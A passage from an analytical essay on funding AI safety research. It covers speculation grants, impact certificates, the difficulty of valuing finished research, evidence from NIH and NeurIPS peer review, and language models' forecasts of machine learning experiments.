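The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a related method with much more money. About 40 "speculators" each recommend fast grants, called Speculation Grants, from a budget that Jaan Tallinn provides. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) gives their combined budget as about $20 million, up from $4 million at the start.

In the fund's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant to an institute, which leaves her with $150,000. At the next S-process round, the recommenders value the grant against the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round, which counts as $1. They find that the $50,000 was worth $33,000. If Alice is a recommender herself, the software first removes her valuations.

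Tallinn also chooses how much money to add back to the speculators' budgets, and the software divides it in proportion to the value of their grants. If the total is three times the grants' combined value, Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her budget rises to $249,000. She would have gained from any value above about $16,700. Lightspeed Grants used a similar method, with some of the same speculators' budgets.

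This rewards speculators for predicting what the recommenders will think in the next round. It doesn't test whether the research succeeded, because many projects will barely have started by then, and the recommenders' valuations are also hurried estimates made in advance. A speculator who backs a strange project that succeeds five years later could still lose budget next year. The fund does pay for AI safety research this way, but it settles the reward too early for the scheme to be evidence that paying for finished work is effective.

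### Money in advance and doubts about later payment

The most obvious objection is that researchers have to pay rent before they have results. A prize alone favours people who have savings or an employer who will wait for the money. Certificates solve this only if enough investors take part, which they didn't in 2024. Speculation Grants avoid the problem because the speculators spend Tallinn's money and risk only their future budgets. Christiano suggested combining grants with prizes. In the earlier example, the large funder could pay $10,000 at the start for a third of the certificate, so investors would need to supply only the other $10,000.

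Investors also have good reason to doubt that a later funder will pay. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* said only that funders had "expressed interest", and one of these potential buyers, the Long-Term Future Fund, has since closed. A funder can reassure investors by setting money aside and publishing the rules, and several independent buyers would be safer than one.

However, a fixed sum can pay the best projects much less than they are worth. In an example from the 2023 rules, three projects prove to be worth $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000 but share a pot of $20,000, so the best receives only $14,000. If value is heavy-tailed, this removes much of the reward for finding the rare large success.

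### Rewards for harmful gambles

These markets can also reward projects that do more harm than good on average. Suppose the project in the earlier example still has a 30% chance of producing $100,000 of value, but also has a 20% chance of doing $500,000 of harm. Its expected value is $30,000 − $100,000 = −$70,000. An investor would still value the certificate at $30,000, because the most they can lose is the price of the shares. This problem also applies to safety research, which can backfire.

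A reader of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* saw the same risk in speculation grants. Suppose 40 speculators each make one $50,000 grant and will share $2 million at the next round. One grant has a 10% chance of looking 100 times as valuable as each of the others, and otherwise earns nothing. If it succeeds, its backer gets 100/139 of the money, or about $1.44 million. The backer therefore gets about $144,000 on average, however much harm the project does when it fails. The most reckless speculator gains most, because the reward is larger if everyone else refuses to back such projects.

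This assumes the recommenders can't give a grant a negative value, but the fund's published formula leaves that unclear. If they could, a harmful grant might cost its backer more than the original $50,000. The penalty would still be limited, since a speculator can't lose more than the whole budget.

*Being an individual alignment grantmaker* describes a remedy called "attributed impact". Later funders would never credit a project with more than market participants' estimate of its expected value in advance. The harmful project had a negative expected value, so it would earn nothing even if it succeeded, and investors would have no reason to back it.

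Applied literally, this rule would also stop good but risky projects. Without the possible harm, the $20,000 project has an expected value of $30,000. If the funder paid at most that much for a success, a 30% chance of success would be worth only $9,000 to an investor. The funder could instead use the advance estimate only as a test, and pay full value for any successful project that passed. Someone would still have to estimate the chance and size of the harm before the work began, so the funder couldn't leave all the forecasting to investors.

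## Can the value of finished safety research be measured?

Paying for results and scoring forecasts of value both require somebody to judge what finished research was worth. Since nobody can observe a fall in the risk of catastrophe, evaluators use other yardsticks. For the $400,000 lie detector, they could ask these questions:

| Yardstick | Question about the detector | What the answer misses |
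|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Did the team release a working detector? | Whether anybody needed it |
| Citations | How many later papers cite it? | Use by people who don't publish, and whether the citing papers approve of it |
| Adoption | Has an AI company or a government used it? | Secret use, and harm from trusting it too much |
| Later funding | Has the team raised more money? | Whether the later funders chose well |
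| Expert ratings | Do other researchers think it was important? | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Estimated risk reduction | How much less likely is a catastrophe? | Nothing in principle, but nobody can check the answer |

It is easiest to check whether a project delivered what it planned, but this can make the work look more or less valuable than it was. In July 2023, two of Manifund's regrantors gave small grants for interpretability work, including $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which planned to make a game. Neuronpedia dropped the game and built free interpretability tools that, according to Manifund, DeepMind and Anthropic now use. An evaluator who compared the result with the plan would have marked the project as a failure.

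Adoption is probably the best checkable measure of research value, and FutureSearch used it as a forecast target for AI Safety Camp, but it doesn't show whether the research made AI safer. Dan Hendrycks's $190,000 grant in January 2024 paid for a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, which Manifund describes as the standard benchmark for research on making models forget such knowledge. That is good evidence that researchers found the questions useful, but not that any company's model is safer.

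Estimated risk reduction is the quantity funders care about, but its accuracy depends on who makes the estimate. In a 2022 experiment, one judge's two estimates of the same grant often did not overlap.

### Delay, credit, failure and hindsight

All six yardsticks give different results depending on when an evaluator applies them. An evaluator who waits longer sees more of the consequences but has more trouble tracing them to the grant.

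Most successful projects also have several contributors. Suppose the detector is worth 100 units and needs both a funder's grant and free computing from a company. It would be worth nothing if either were missing, so the funder and the company can each claim a counterfactual value of 100, for a total of 200. One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. Each adds nothing when joining first and 100 when joining second, so each gets 50. If either contribution would have been enough alone, both counterfactual values would be zero, but the Shapley values would still be 50 each. Two careful evaluators can therefore give the same grant different values only because they divide credit differently.

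Measures of research value also tend to undervalue negative results. If the detector doesn't work, and the team's explanation persuades two other groups not to spend $200,000 each on the same idea, the negative result has saved $400,000. But few people will cite the result, nobody will adopt the detector, and the two groups may never mention that the result changed their plans.

Hindsight also causes errors, because an evaluator who knows that a team later became famous will probably find its early papers more impressive. People also tend to confuse the value of the result with the quality of the funding decision, although a grant can succeed or fail whether or not it was sensible. To score a forecast of value, an evaluator has to judge only the result, not the intentions behind it or how well the proposal was written.

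### Sempere's review of 23 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants had at least two years to produce something before anyone outside the fund reviewed them as a group. Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, examined the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum briefly for each grantee, and contacted few people. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of conflicts of interest. The other 23 came out like this:

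| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere gave a success rate of 30 to 40%. The true figure could be much higher, because he couldn't judge six grants that had received more than a third of the money. If all six succeeded, the rate would be 74%. He was at first inclined to treat a lack of public information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

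A bigger problem is that the fund hadn't recorded forecasts for these grants, so Sempere had to use its published reasons to judge what it had expected. Those reasons could be very brief. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) explained a $50,000 grant for a two-year postdoc at Harvard by naming the researcher's topics and adding that an academic it trusted had a positive impression of him. Two reviewers could easily read different expectations into that. The even split between six grants that did better than expected and six that did worse may therefore only reflect how Sempere judged the fund's expectations, rather than good calibration by the fund.

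Sempere rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, as more successful than expected. His rating measures the size of the audience rather than the videos' effects. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, so the fund paid less than 10 cents a view. Sempere wrote that the defining factor was probably whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he couldn't tell.

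Sempere found the overall success rate a little disappointing, but added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. We can't tell from his table which reading is right, because it has no category for an enormous success. One of the six best grants could be worth more than the other 22 together, or all six could have done slightly better than he expected.

He kept his assessments of individual grants private, apart from two examples, because mistakes could hurt the grantees. Some fund members who read the full version found it at least somewhat useful. Withholding the assessments was considerate, but it means outsiders can't check or repeat his ratings.

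### What the fund said about later evaluations

Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, complained that EA Funds published reports on the grants it made but few on their outcomes. The main example was $100,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund gave a company in July 2022 for a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off.

A representative of the fund agreed that it should publish more retrospective evaluations. The fund had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results, and the representative didn't explain why. Better evaluation was supposed to become a priority in the second half of 2024. The fund closed in August 2026, and there is no public sign that it produced a systematic review of its more than 820 grants.

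The fund could have worked from the progress reports that grantees sent every six months. The main obstacle was probably staff time. In the comments on *Review of Past Grants*, one reader proposed spending 2% of the money on outside evaluators. The fund's total was just under $35 million, so that would have been about $700,000, or $850 a grant, which might buy a day or two of a specialist's time. That is more time than Sempere could give each grant, but hardly enough to trace a research paper's influence.

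The member who had handled the video game application called the grant "bad in-retrospect", since the company didn't seem to have produced much, and nobody disputed that. But the member and a colleague at the fund then disagreed completely about the value of *Universal Paperclips*, a popular browser game in which an AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Both knew that the game was finished and had attracted at least 450,000 players in its first 11 days. The colleague knew of nobody it had persuaded to work on safety, and thought it had almost no traceable long-term effect. The member knew several people who had come across safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000.

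Each was relying on a small, accidental sample of acquaintances, though they didn't disagree about the game's delivery or popularity. The member suggested a survey of safety researchers, which could narrow the disagreement, and expected one or two respondents to mention the game. Even with the results, both sides would have to agree on how much a new researcher is worth and how much credit to give a game that person played years earlier.

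### The 53-fold return on Timaeus

Manifund avoids these questions by treating later funding as a market price. In a post about its first grant to Timaeus, Manifund (2026) asks how much the grant would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,200 from Manifund's regrantors. Manifund credits Timaeus with $32 million, or 20% of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, which Timaeus joined in 2026. That is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023, so the regrantors' stake would have grown to $7.6 million. Manifund has spent $5.2 million on regranting in total.

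The 20% is a guess. Manifund calls it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but also thinks Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK AI Security Institute, may deserve a lot of the credit. The stake repays the whole regranting budget only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit.

Manifund also assumes that donors buy the same share of the organisation each year, but it ignores dilution. When a startup issues new shares, the old ones become a smaller part of the company. Timaeus raised money again in 2024 and 2025, before the Resolution grant. If donors bought 20% each time, those three later rounds would leave the original stake at 0.8³, or 51%, of its former size. The last column of this table makes that correction:

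| Timaeus's share of the credit | Growth without dilution | Value of Manifund's stake | Value after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 133-fold | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |
| 20% | 53-fold | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 10% | 27-fold | $3.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 5% | 13-fold | $1.9 million | $1.0 million |

With dilution, the stake no longer repays the $5.2 million if Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit, which is Manifund's own figure. Timaeus would have to deserve about 27%. That could still be right, but the conclusion depends on two numbers that nobody can look up.

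A more basic difficulty is that Coefficient Giving is paying the $160 million for what it expects Resolution to achieve, so Manifund has checked one forecast against another. The 53-fold return will stay the same even if Resolution's research turns out to be useless. A startup's valuation is also a forecast, but sales eventually test it, while a charity can keep raising money on its reputation.

Early grants can create some of that reputation. If Timaeus's co-founder Jesse Hoogland is right that the regrantors' public support helped the team raise money, later funders weren't judging the regrantors' choice independently. The field also has much more funding now. Coefficient Giving's commitments to safety and related work are on course to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024, so almost any organisation that survived from 2023 would look like a good investment by this measure.

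The research itself is better evidence, though harder to turn into a multiple. The first grant was meant to establish whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. Richardson thought it was, because Timaeus and its collaborators had published numerous papers and seemed to him to have confirmed the importance of sudden changes during training. But he works for Manifund and described his understanding of the subject as shallow, so an interpretability researcher with no connection to Manifund or Timaeus would be a more convincing judge.

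Manifund was also raising money for its next programme when it repeated the 53-fold claim. It chose successful grants to describe, with help from an AI tool that ranked its past grants in hindsight. It claims about a tenfold return on its $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. That figure is based on Manifund's own estimate of a later funding round. But Manifund publishes all its regrants, so an outsider could evaluate the programme without selecting only the successful grants.

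### Asking the grantees

Scott Alexander has followed up on his ACX Grants more systematically, although most of them have nothing to do with AI safety. In 2022 he asked the first group to rate their progress from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning "about as well as expected". The average was 6.5. Astral Codex Ten published 33 ratings, of which 24 were above 5 and five were below it. It listed seven other projects without a rating.

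Alexander offered three explanations. The grantees might have been too pessimistic when they applied, they might have exaggerated their progress, or things might really have gone better than expected, since a rush of new philanthropic money had reached several of them that year. He couldn't tell which was right because the applicants hadn't recorded their expectations in a form he could compare with the ratings.

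Some of the ratings also looked too high later. A team that was writing software to check the design of drug trials gave itself 10. It improved its method and showed the software to regulators, but after GPT-4 came out it left the field for AI safety research. An open-source vaccine group gave itself 6, and by 2025 Alexander thought it had mostly fizzled out. He thought he should have been able to predict this before making the grant, though that may be hindsight.

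Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers 73 grants from two rounds and shows how much an evaluator can miss by relying on grantees' replies. Seventeen entries note that the grantee sent no update that year, partly because some requests had gone to spam folders. Scott Alexander filled some of these gaps from websites or earlier reports, but found nothing for two of the projects. The silent grantees may just have been busy, but if their projects did worse than the rest, an average of the replies would overstate the programme's results.

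Even with complete information, Alexander sometimes found it hard to judge a grant's value. One grant paid for a survey of attitudes to human challenge trials, which the team published in *PLOS ONE*. Alexander thought the paper was great and assumed it would change some minds, because he trusted the team's judgement, but he found its effects hard to measure. Another team campaigned for a new voting system in Seattle. The city council put forward a rival system, apparently to defeat the campaign, and voters narrowly approved the rival. Alexander asked whether that counted as a success.

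He was most ambivalent about his science grants, many of which had led to published papers but no clear practical change. For a project on making human eggs and sperm in the lab, the only evaluator he trusted to understand the results had recently started a competing company. Safety research has the same problem, because the people best able to judge a narrow topic are often the grantee's collaborators or rivals.

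To check the whole programme, Alexander made a calculation like Manifund's. He valued the startups from his grants at about $50 million and assumed that an early investor would own 5%, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the projects were startups, so if the charitable ones did equally well, they would be "worth" another $10 million. The programme had cost about $3 million. One company accounted for much of the value, and nothing connects a charity's success to the price of a startup. Alexander recognised this and said he didn't treat the result as a real number.

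### LessWrong's delayed vote

Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong, an online forum that asks its members each winter to reconsider older posts. The review that starts at the end of 2020, for example, covers the posts of 2019, so every post is about one to two years old by then. LessWrong introduced the review so that readers could judge work after the initial excitement had faded and flaws had had time to appear. It has three stages:

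1. Members spend two weeks nominating posts, and a post needs two preliminary votes to go further.
2. They spend four weeks discussing the nominated posts. Only posts with at least one written review reach the final vote.
3. They vote for two weeks under a quadratic system, in which each extra vote for the same post costs more than the last.

According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, members wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them. Of the nominated posts, 196 received a written review and a positive vote total, and the top 50 joined the forum's "Best of" list. In all, 363 people voted. The forum gives more weight to votes from members with more karma, the points other members award for posts and comments. Long-standing members' votes typically have eight or nine times the basic weight, and a few members' votes have 14 times.

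This is about the closest thing the field has to a regular, delayed judgement of its writing, and far more people take part than any funder could hire. But the voters are judging posts for a general audience, so a safety funder shouldn't treat their ranking as a measure of how much each post reduced risk. In *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, first place went to a paper on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. A guide to interior decorating came 27th, ahead of the post that set out Timaeus's research agenda (53rd) and Anthropic's paper on breaking a language model's activity into understandable features (74th).

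*The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents* describes the same bias from a gambler's point of view. When a post reaches 100 karma, the forum automatically opens a prediction market on whether it will make the top 50. Each market starts at 14%, because about 50 of the 364 posts that had reached 100 karma would be chosen. The article recommends betting against narrow research posts, even useful ones. One example is a list of 45 interpretability project ideas, which could help the right reader but had almost no chance of making the top 50.

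These markets do record a probability before a fixed group of people gives its verdict, which safety grants usually don't. A funder could copy this by recording forecasts of how a panel of specialists will later judge the value of the research. The panel would have to work more independently than LessWrong's voters, who can see the author's name, the post's karma and one another's reviews.

### How closely would independent evaluators agree?

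A funder could test whether value is measurable by asking two specialists to assess the same finished grants independently, without knowing what the funder had predicted. Each would estimate how many times more valuable one project was than another, counting negative results and using the same rule for dividing shared credit.

Suppose the true values, in powers of ten, have a spread of s, and each evaluator's errors have a typical size of n. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of estimates will be about:

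s² / (s² + n²)

This correlation between evaluators is the same fraction that determined how far to shrink an advance estimate. If the errors are as large as the real differences between projects, it is 0.5. It also limits how well any forecaster can score. Even a funder who knew every project's true value would have a correlation of only 0.71, the square root of 0.5, with one evaluator's verdicts. If the evaluators' correlation were 0.1, that funder would score only 0.32 and might be hard to distinguish from a mediocre one. Averaging the verdicts of five such evaluators would raise the score to 0.60, as long as they make different mistakes.

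The test would need a fairly large sample. With 23 grants, as in Sempere's review, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.75. With 100 grants, the range would narrow to about 0.35 to 0.65. A random sample could also miss the rare large successes, so the funder should add any grants that outsiders nominate as outstanding and report those separately.

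High agreement wouldn't prove the evaluators right. Both would recognise Timaeus, whatever the funder hid from them, and might rate it highly because of the $160 million. The funder could reduce this problem by choosing evaluators from different research traditions or by asking them to cite specific uses of the work. Low agreement would be easier to interpret. If well-informed people who had studied the same finished projects couldn't agree which were the most valuable, the funder would have no reliable outcome against which to score its forecasts.

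## Do advance judgements predict which research succeeds?

Even if specialists agreed perfectly about the value of finished research, a funder would struggle to check whether its scores had predicted that value, because it usually sees results only for the projects it funded. This makes good judgement look worse than it is.

### How selection hides good judgement

Suppose a funder scores 1,000 applications and pays for the best 100. Its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the projects' eventual value, and both follow normal distributions. The 100 winners all have high scores, so the spread of their scores is only 41% of the spread among the full 1,000. The luck that the scores couldn't foresee varies as much as ever. Among the winners, the correlation between score and value is therefore:

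ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applications, and u is the spread of the winners' scores divided by the spread of all applications' scores. If r = 0.5 and u = 0.41, the correlation among the winners is 0.23. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

The average winner's value is 0.88 standard deviations above that of the average application. Perfect foresight would have achieved a gain of 1.75 and random selection a gain of zero, so this funder achieved half the possible gain. Under these assumptions, that share always equals the correlation between scores and value among all applications. The scores explain 25% of the variation in value among all applications but only 5% among the winners, so someone who studied only the winners might wrongly conclude that scoring was useless.

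Funders also have too few finished grants to measure such a weak correlation. They would need about 145 for an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.23 from zero. If they could see how a random sample of all applications would have turned out, about 30 applications would be enough. Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund covered 23 grants and no rejected applications.

None of this is evidence that a particular funder has good judgement, because a funder who guessed would also find little or no correlation between its judgements and its grantees' success. The low resolution of Open Philanthropy's forecasts is hard to interpret for the same reason, since they were all about approved grants.

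### Two readings of the same health grants

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks panels of scientists to score proposals. It then gives each proposal a percentile, from 0 for the best to 100 for the worst, and mostly funds proposals in that order until the money runs out.

In 2015, two economists compared the percentile scores that review panels gave 137,215 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. These figures compare grants from the same panel and year, and control for the applicants' past publications, earlier grants, experience and institutions. Before controlling for applicants' backgrounds, the gap in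 citations was about 20%, so three-quarters of the gap remained afterwards. The panels probably learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It included only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because by then the NIH seldom funded anything worse. Within this group, percentiles accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better percentile than one from the less-cited half only about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations.

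Much of this disagreement is about how to describe a weak relationship. The average grant in the full data received 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43. That is small compared with the standard deviation of 574, which is large because a few grants received thousands of citations. It corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08, and the figures from Fang and colleagues imply about 0.09. An agency that spends $30 billion a year should care about a 15% difference in average citations, but an official choosing between two good proposals would learn very little from their percentiles.

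Range restriction also lowers the correlation. A correlation of 0.09 among the best fifth of proposals would imply about 0.19 among all of them if both variables were normally distributed. Citations aren't, so this is only a rough estimate.

Fang and colleagues also suggested two reasons the correlation could arise even if the panels could not predict which grants would succeed. First, citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while competition for grants grew, so recent grants tended to have both better percentiles and more citations. Second, the NIH often cut the budgets of grants it approved despite poor percentiles, which could have reduced their citations. The economists compared grants only within the same year, which deals with the first explanation but not the second.

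Both analyses suggest that the panels were best at recognising the very strongest proposals. Fang and colleagues found that grants with percentiles of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, but found no such advantage from 3 onwards. The economists counted papers that were among the most-cited 0.1% of their year. They estimated that a grant near percentile 0 produced about 0.05 more of these papers than a grant near percentile 10, a difference as large as the average number per grant. Between percentiles 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004.

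This is encouraging for supporters of hits-based giving. But the economists had no results for rejected proposals, so they couldn't tell whether the panels had turned down even better ones.

Officials made exceptions to fund about 1% of the grants, which had percentiles worse than 50. Among these, worse percentiles went with more citations, probably because officials had reserved exceptions for proposals they had good reason to think the panel had underrated. Scores can therefore look useless as predictors when a funder also uses other information well.

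### Reviewers' scores and later citations at NeurIPS

Machine learning is closer to AI safety than medicine is, and the organisers of one of its conferences, NeurIPS, have traced many of the papers they rejected. In 2014, they asked two independent committees to review about a tenth of the 1,678 papers submitted. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the conference that year, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. Committees choosing at random would have agreed on about a quarter. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 and again found that a second review would have changed about half of the accepted list.

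Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' ratings with the number of times other papers had cited each one. They used a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate:

| Papers | Reviewers' rating | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Quality | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Potential for a major impact | 0.16 |
| 414 accepted | Confidence in their own review | 0.25 |
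| 680 rejected | Quality | 0.22 |

They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of this is range restriction: the accepted papers' scores are closer together, which weakens their correlation with citations. If scores had the same relationship with citations throughout, the correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among accepted ones. The actual correlation was 0.05, about two standard errors lower, so the reviewers probably were worse at ranking the strong papers, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

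Cortes and Lawrence also traced only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and the missing ones may well have been weaker. They couldn't fairly compare the citations of accepted and rejected papers, because acceptance brings a paper attention. Still, the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Reviewers weren't trying to predict anything when they rated their confidence, but Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and are also easier to cite. A safety funder could try giving extra weight to clear proposals, but clarity might predict only how many people read the work.

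The NIH's panels seem to have been best at distinguishing among the top proposals, while the NeurIPS reviewers seem to have been worst at distinguishing among the top papers. A hits-based funder needs to know which pattern applies to safety research. The NIH analysis is far larger, but the NeurIPS reviewers were reading finished papers, an advantage no funder has.

### Research ideas rated before and after the work

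Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, largely avoided range restriction by having researchers carry out ideas regardless of how experts had rated them on a scale of 1 to 10. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. Human researchers proposed some, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the others.

The experiment then gave each of 43 researchers one idea at random from the topics they preferred. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed the idea. The average overall ratings were:

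| Source of ideas | Number | Before the work | After the work | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 19 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
| AI agent | 24 | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The AI's ideas looked clearly better than the human ones on paper, but received lower ratings after people had tried them. With only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the AI's ideas fell further in the ratings than the human ones did.

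The correlations are uncertain. With 19 ideas, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the experts may have had useful foresight or none. The most concrete thing they had to predict was how well the methods would work, and their ratings of this also correlated only weakly with the later ratings, at 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for the AI's.

The written reviews suggest why the early ratings were poor forecasts. Experts who saw only an idea often assumed that the method would work. One thought a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but found it hard to predict whether they would. Experts who saw the results considered how well the method performed, which comparisons were missing and how much computing it needed. To save money, researchers had replaced human judges with automatic ones for six of the AI's ideas, but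 leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

A funder could reduce this problem by asking reviewers for separate numbers for the chance that an idea will work and its value if it does, because a single score for promise may mostly reflect the value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is well behind current models, so the gap between human and AI ideas could be quite different now, but human reviewers probably still tend to assume that an idea will work.

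Only six of the 43 projects were about AI safety. Si and colleagues describe three of them: a system that imitates a model forgetting information and two defences against attacks on language models. These received final ratings of 4.5 to 5.3, above the averages for human and AI ideas, but three projects are too few to show whether safety ideas are easier to predict. All six were also short prompting projects, and judging those is very different from judging a research programme that might take five years.

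### Language models as forecasters of experiments

Language models can forecast far more cheaply than experts. FutureSearch's forecasts for safety grants may not be checkable until the end of 2028, but several teams have tested models' forecasts of machine learning experiments whose results they can check immediately.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which would perform better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers. Wen and colleagues expected that models could learn to make these predictions better than human experts by drawing on many more papers. Because a model can seem to predict a result it has already seen, they also tested their own system on unpublished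 projects.

Training on past results appears to help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that training raised a small model's accuracy at choosing between two ideas from 20% to 77%. The rise overstates the training's effect, because guessing would be right half the time. A model that scores 20% probably has some other problem, such as failing to give a usable answer.

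Newer models do much better without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked three AI models to propose and carry out changes to working solutions for eight old machine learning competitions. Five models then saw each solution, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. There were 269 usable ideas. The first column below is the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes:

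| Model | Squared correlation | Correct about direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

The best correlation is therefore 0.7, the square root of 0.49. As in the example of 1,000 applications, this means that a researcher who always ran the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get about 70% of the gain from always choosing the best one. Results varied widely around the average, though, and GPT-6 Astra's squared correlation ranged from 0.81 on one competition to 0.02 on another.

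These figures probably overstate how well the models would choose between real proposals. Bansal and colleagues asked that half of the ideas be designed to make the score worse, to get a good mixture of outcomes, whereas grant applicants are all trying to improve something. That wider range raises the correlation. The competitions were also public, so the models may have read about methods that did well in them.

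Bansal and colleagues' published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the real change averaged only about 0.8. For Kimi K3, it averaged about 0.6. These predictions were too large, so anyone using them should shrink them, just as a funder should shrink its highest estimates to allow for the optimiser's curse. Bansal and colleagues say that every model underestimated large changes. Opus 5.5, for example, predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations when the real one was 2. But that comparison starts with the most extreme results, which are partly luck, so any imperfect forecaster would look too cautious, whereas a funder has to start with the prediction.

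Records of earlier experiments may improve predictions more than a better model would. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, which had taken 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. They asked Claude Opus 5 to rank experiments it hadn't seen, and measured how well its ranking matched the real one. In five settings, records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a different group of five, records only from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

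Wang and colleagues also compared 13 models in one of the settings. The weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without them. But records can mislead a forecaster who doesn't notice how the settings differ. A simple statistical method predicted that a change to one training procedure would help, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The procedure already used a version of that improvement, and the change made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the result almost exactly without any records.

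A safety team could use these methods now to decide which of sixteen variations on a lie detector to train first. Using them to choose between teams is much harder. Each experiment in Wang and colleagues' collection took 65 chip-hours on average and produced a definite score. But a two-year grant produces many results, the researchers change their plans along the way, and nobody has a database showing what thousands of similar grants were worth.

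Models can also forecast which ideas researchers will take up. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 624 forecasting exercises across 52 topics, in which models read the earlier papers and guess the later ones. Funders should be careful with such forecasts, because a grant for an idea that many researchers are about to pursue anyway will probably have little counterfactual value.

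### Why a predictable result may be worth little

Even an accurate forecast of an experiment's result doesn't show whether the experiment is worth funding. Suppose an AI company plans to release a model and relies on a monitor to catch dangerous behaviour. Experts think there is a 90% chance that the monitor works. Releasing the model with a broken monitor would do 100 units of harm, and delaying the release to fix the monitor would do 20. Without further evidence, the company will release the model, because the expected harm from releasing it is 10 units, less than the 20 from delaying.

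A funder could pay for a test that shows for certain whether the monitor works. There is a 90% chance that the test will change nothing and a 10% chance that the company will learn of the fault and delay, which saves 80 units. The test is therefore worth 0.1 × 80 = 8 units before anyone knows the result, and all of that value comes from the result the experts don't expect.

If the experts were 99% sure that the monitor worked, the test would be worth only 0.8 units. At 80% it would be worth 16. At 50% it would be worth 10, because the company would delay without the test, and the test might show that it could safely go ahead. The test is most valuable when going ahead and delaying look about equally good to the company. A surprising result that wouldn't change anyone's plans is worth much less.

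Funders could therefore use forecasts to find experiments whose results well-informed people disagree about, rather than ones that seem likely to succeed. If the monitor works, though, a sensible test may look like a waste of money in hindsight.

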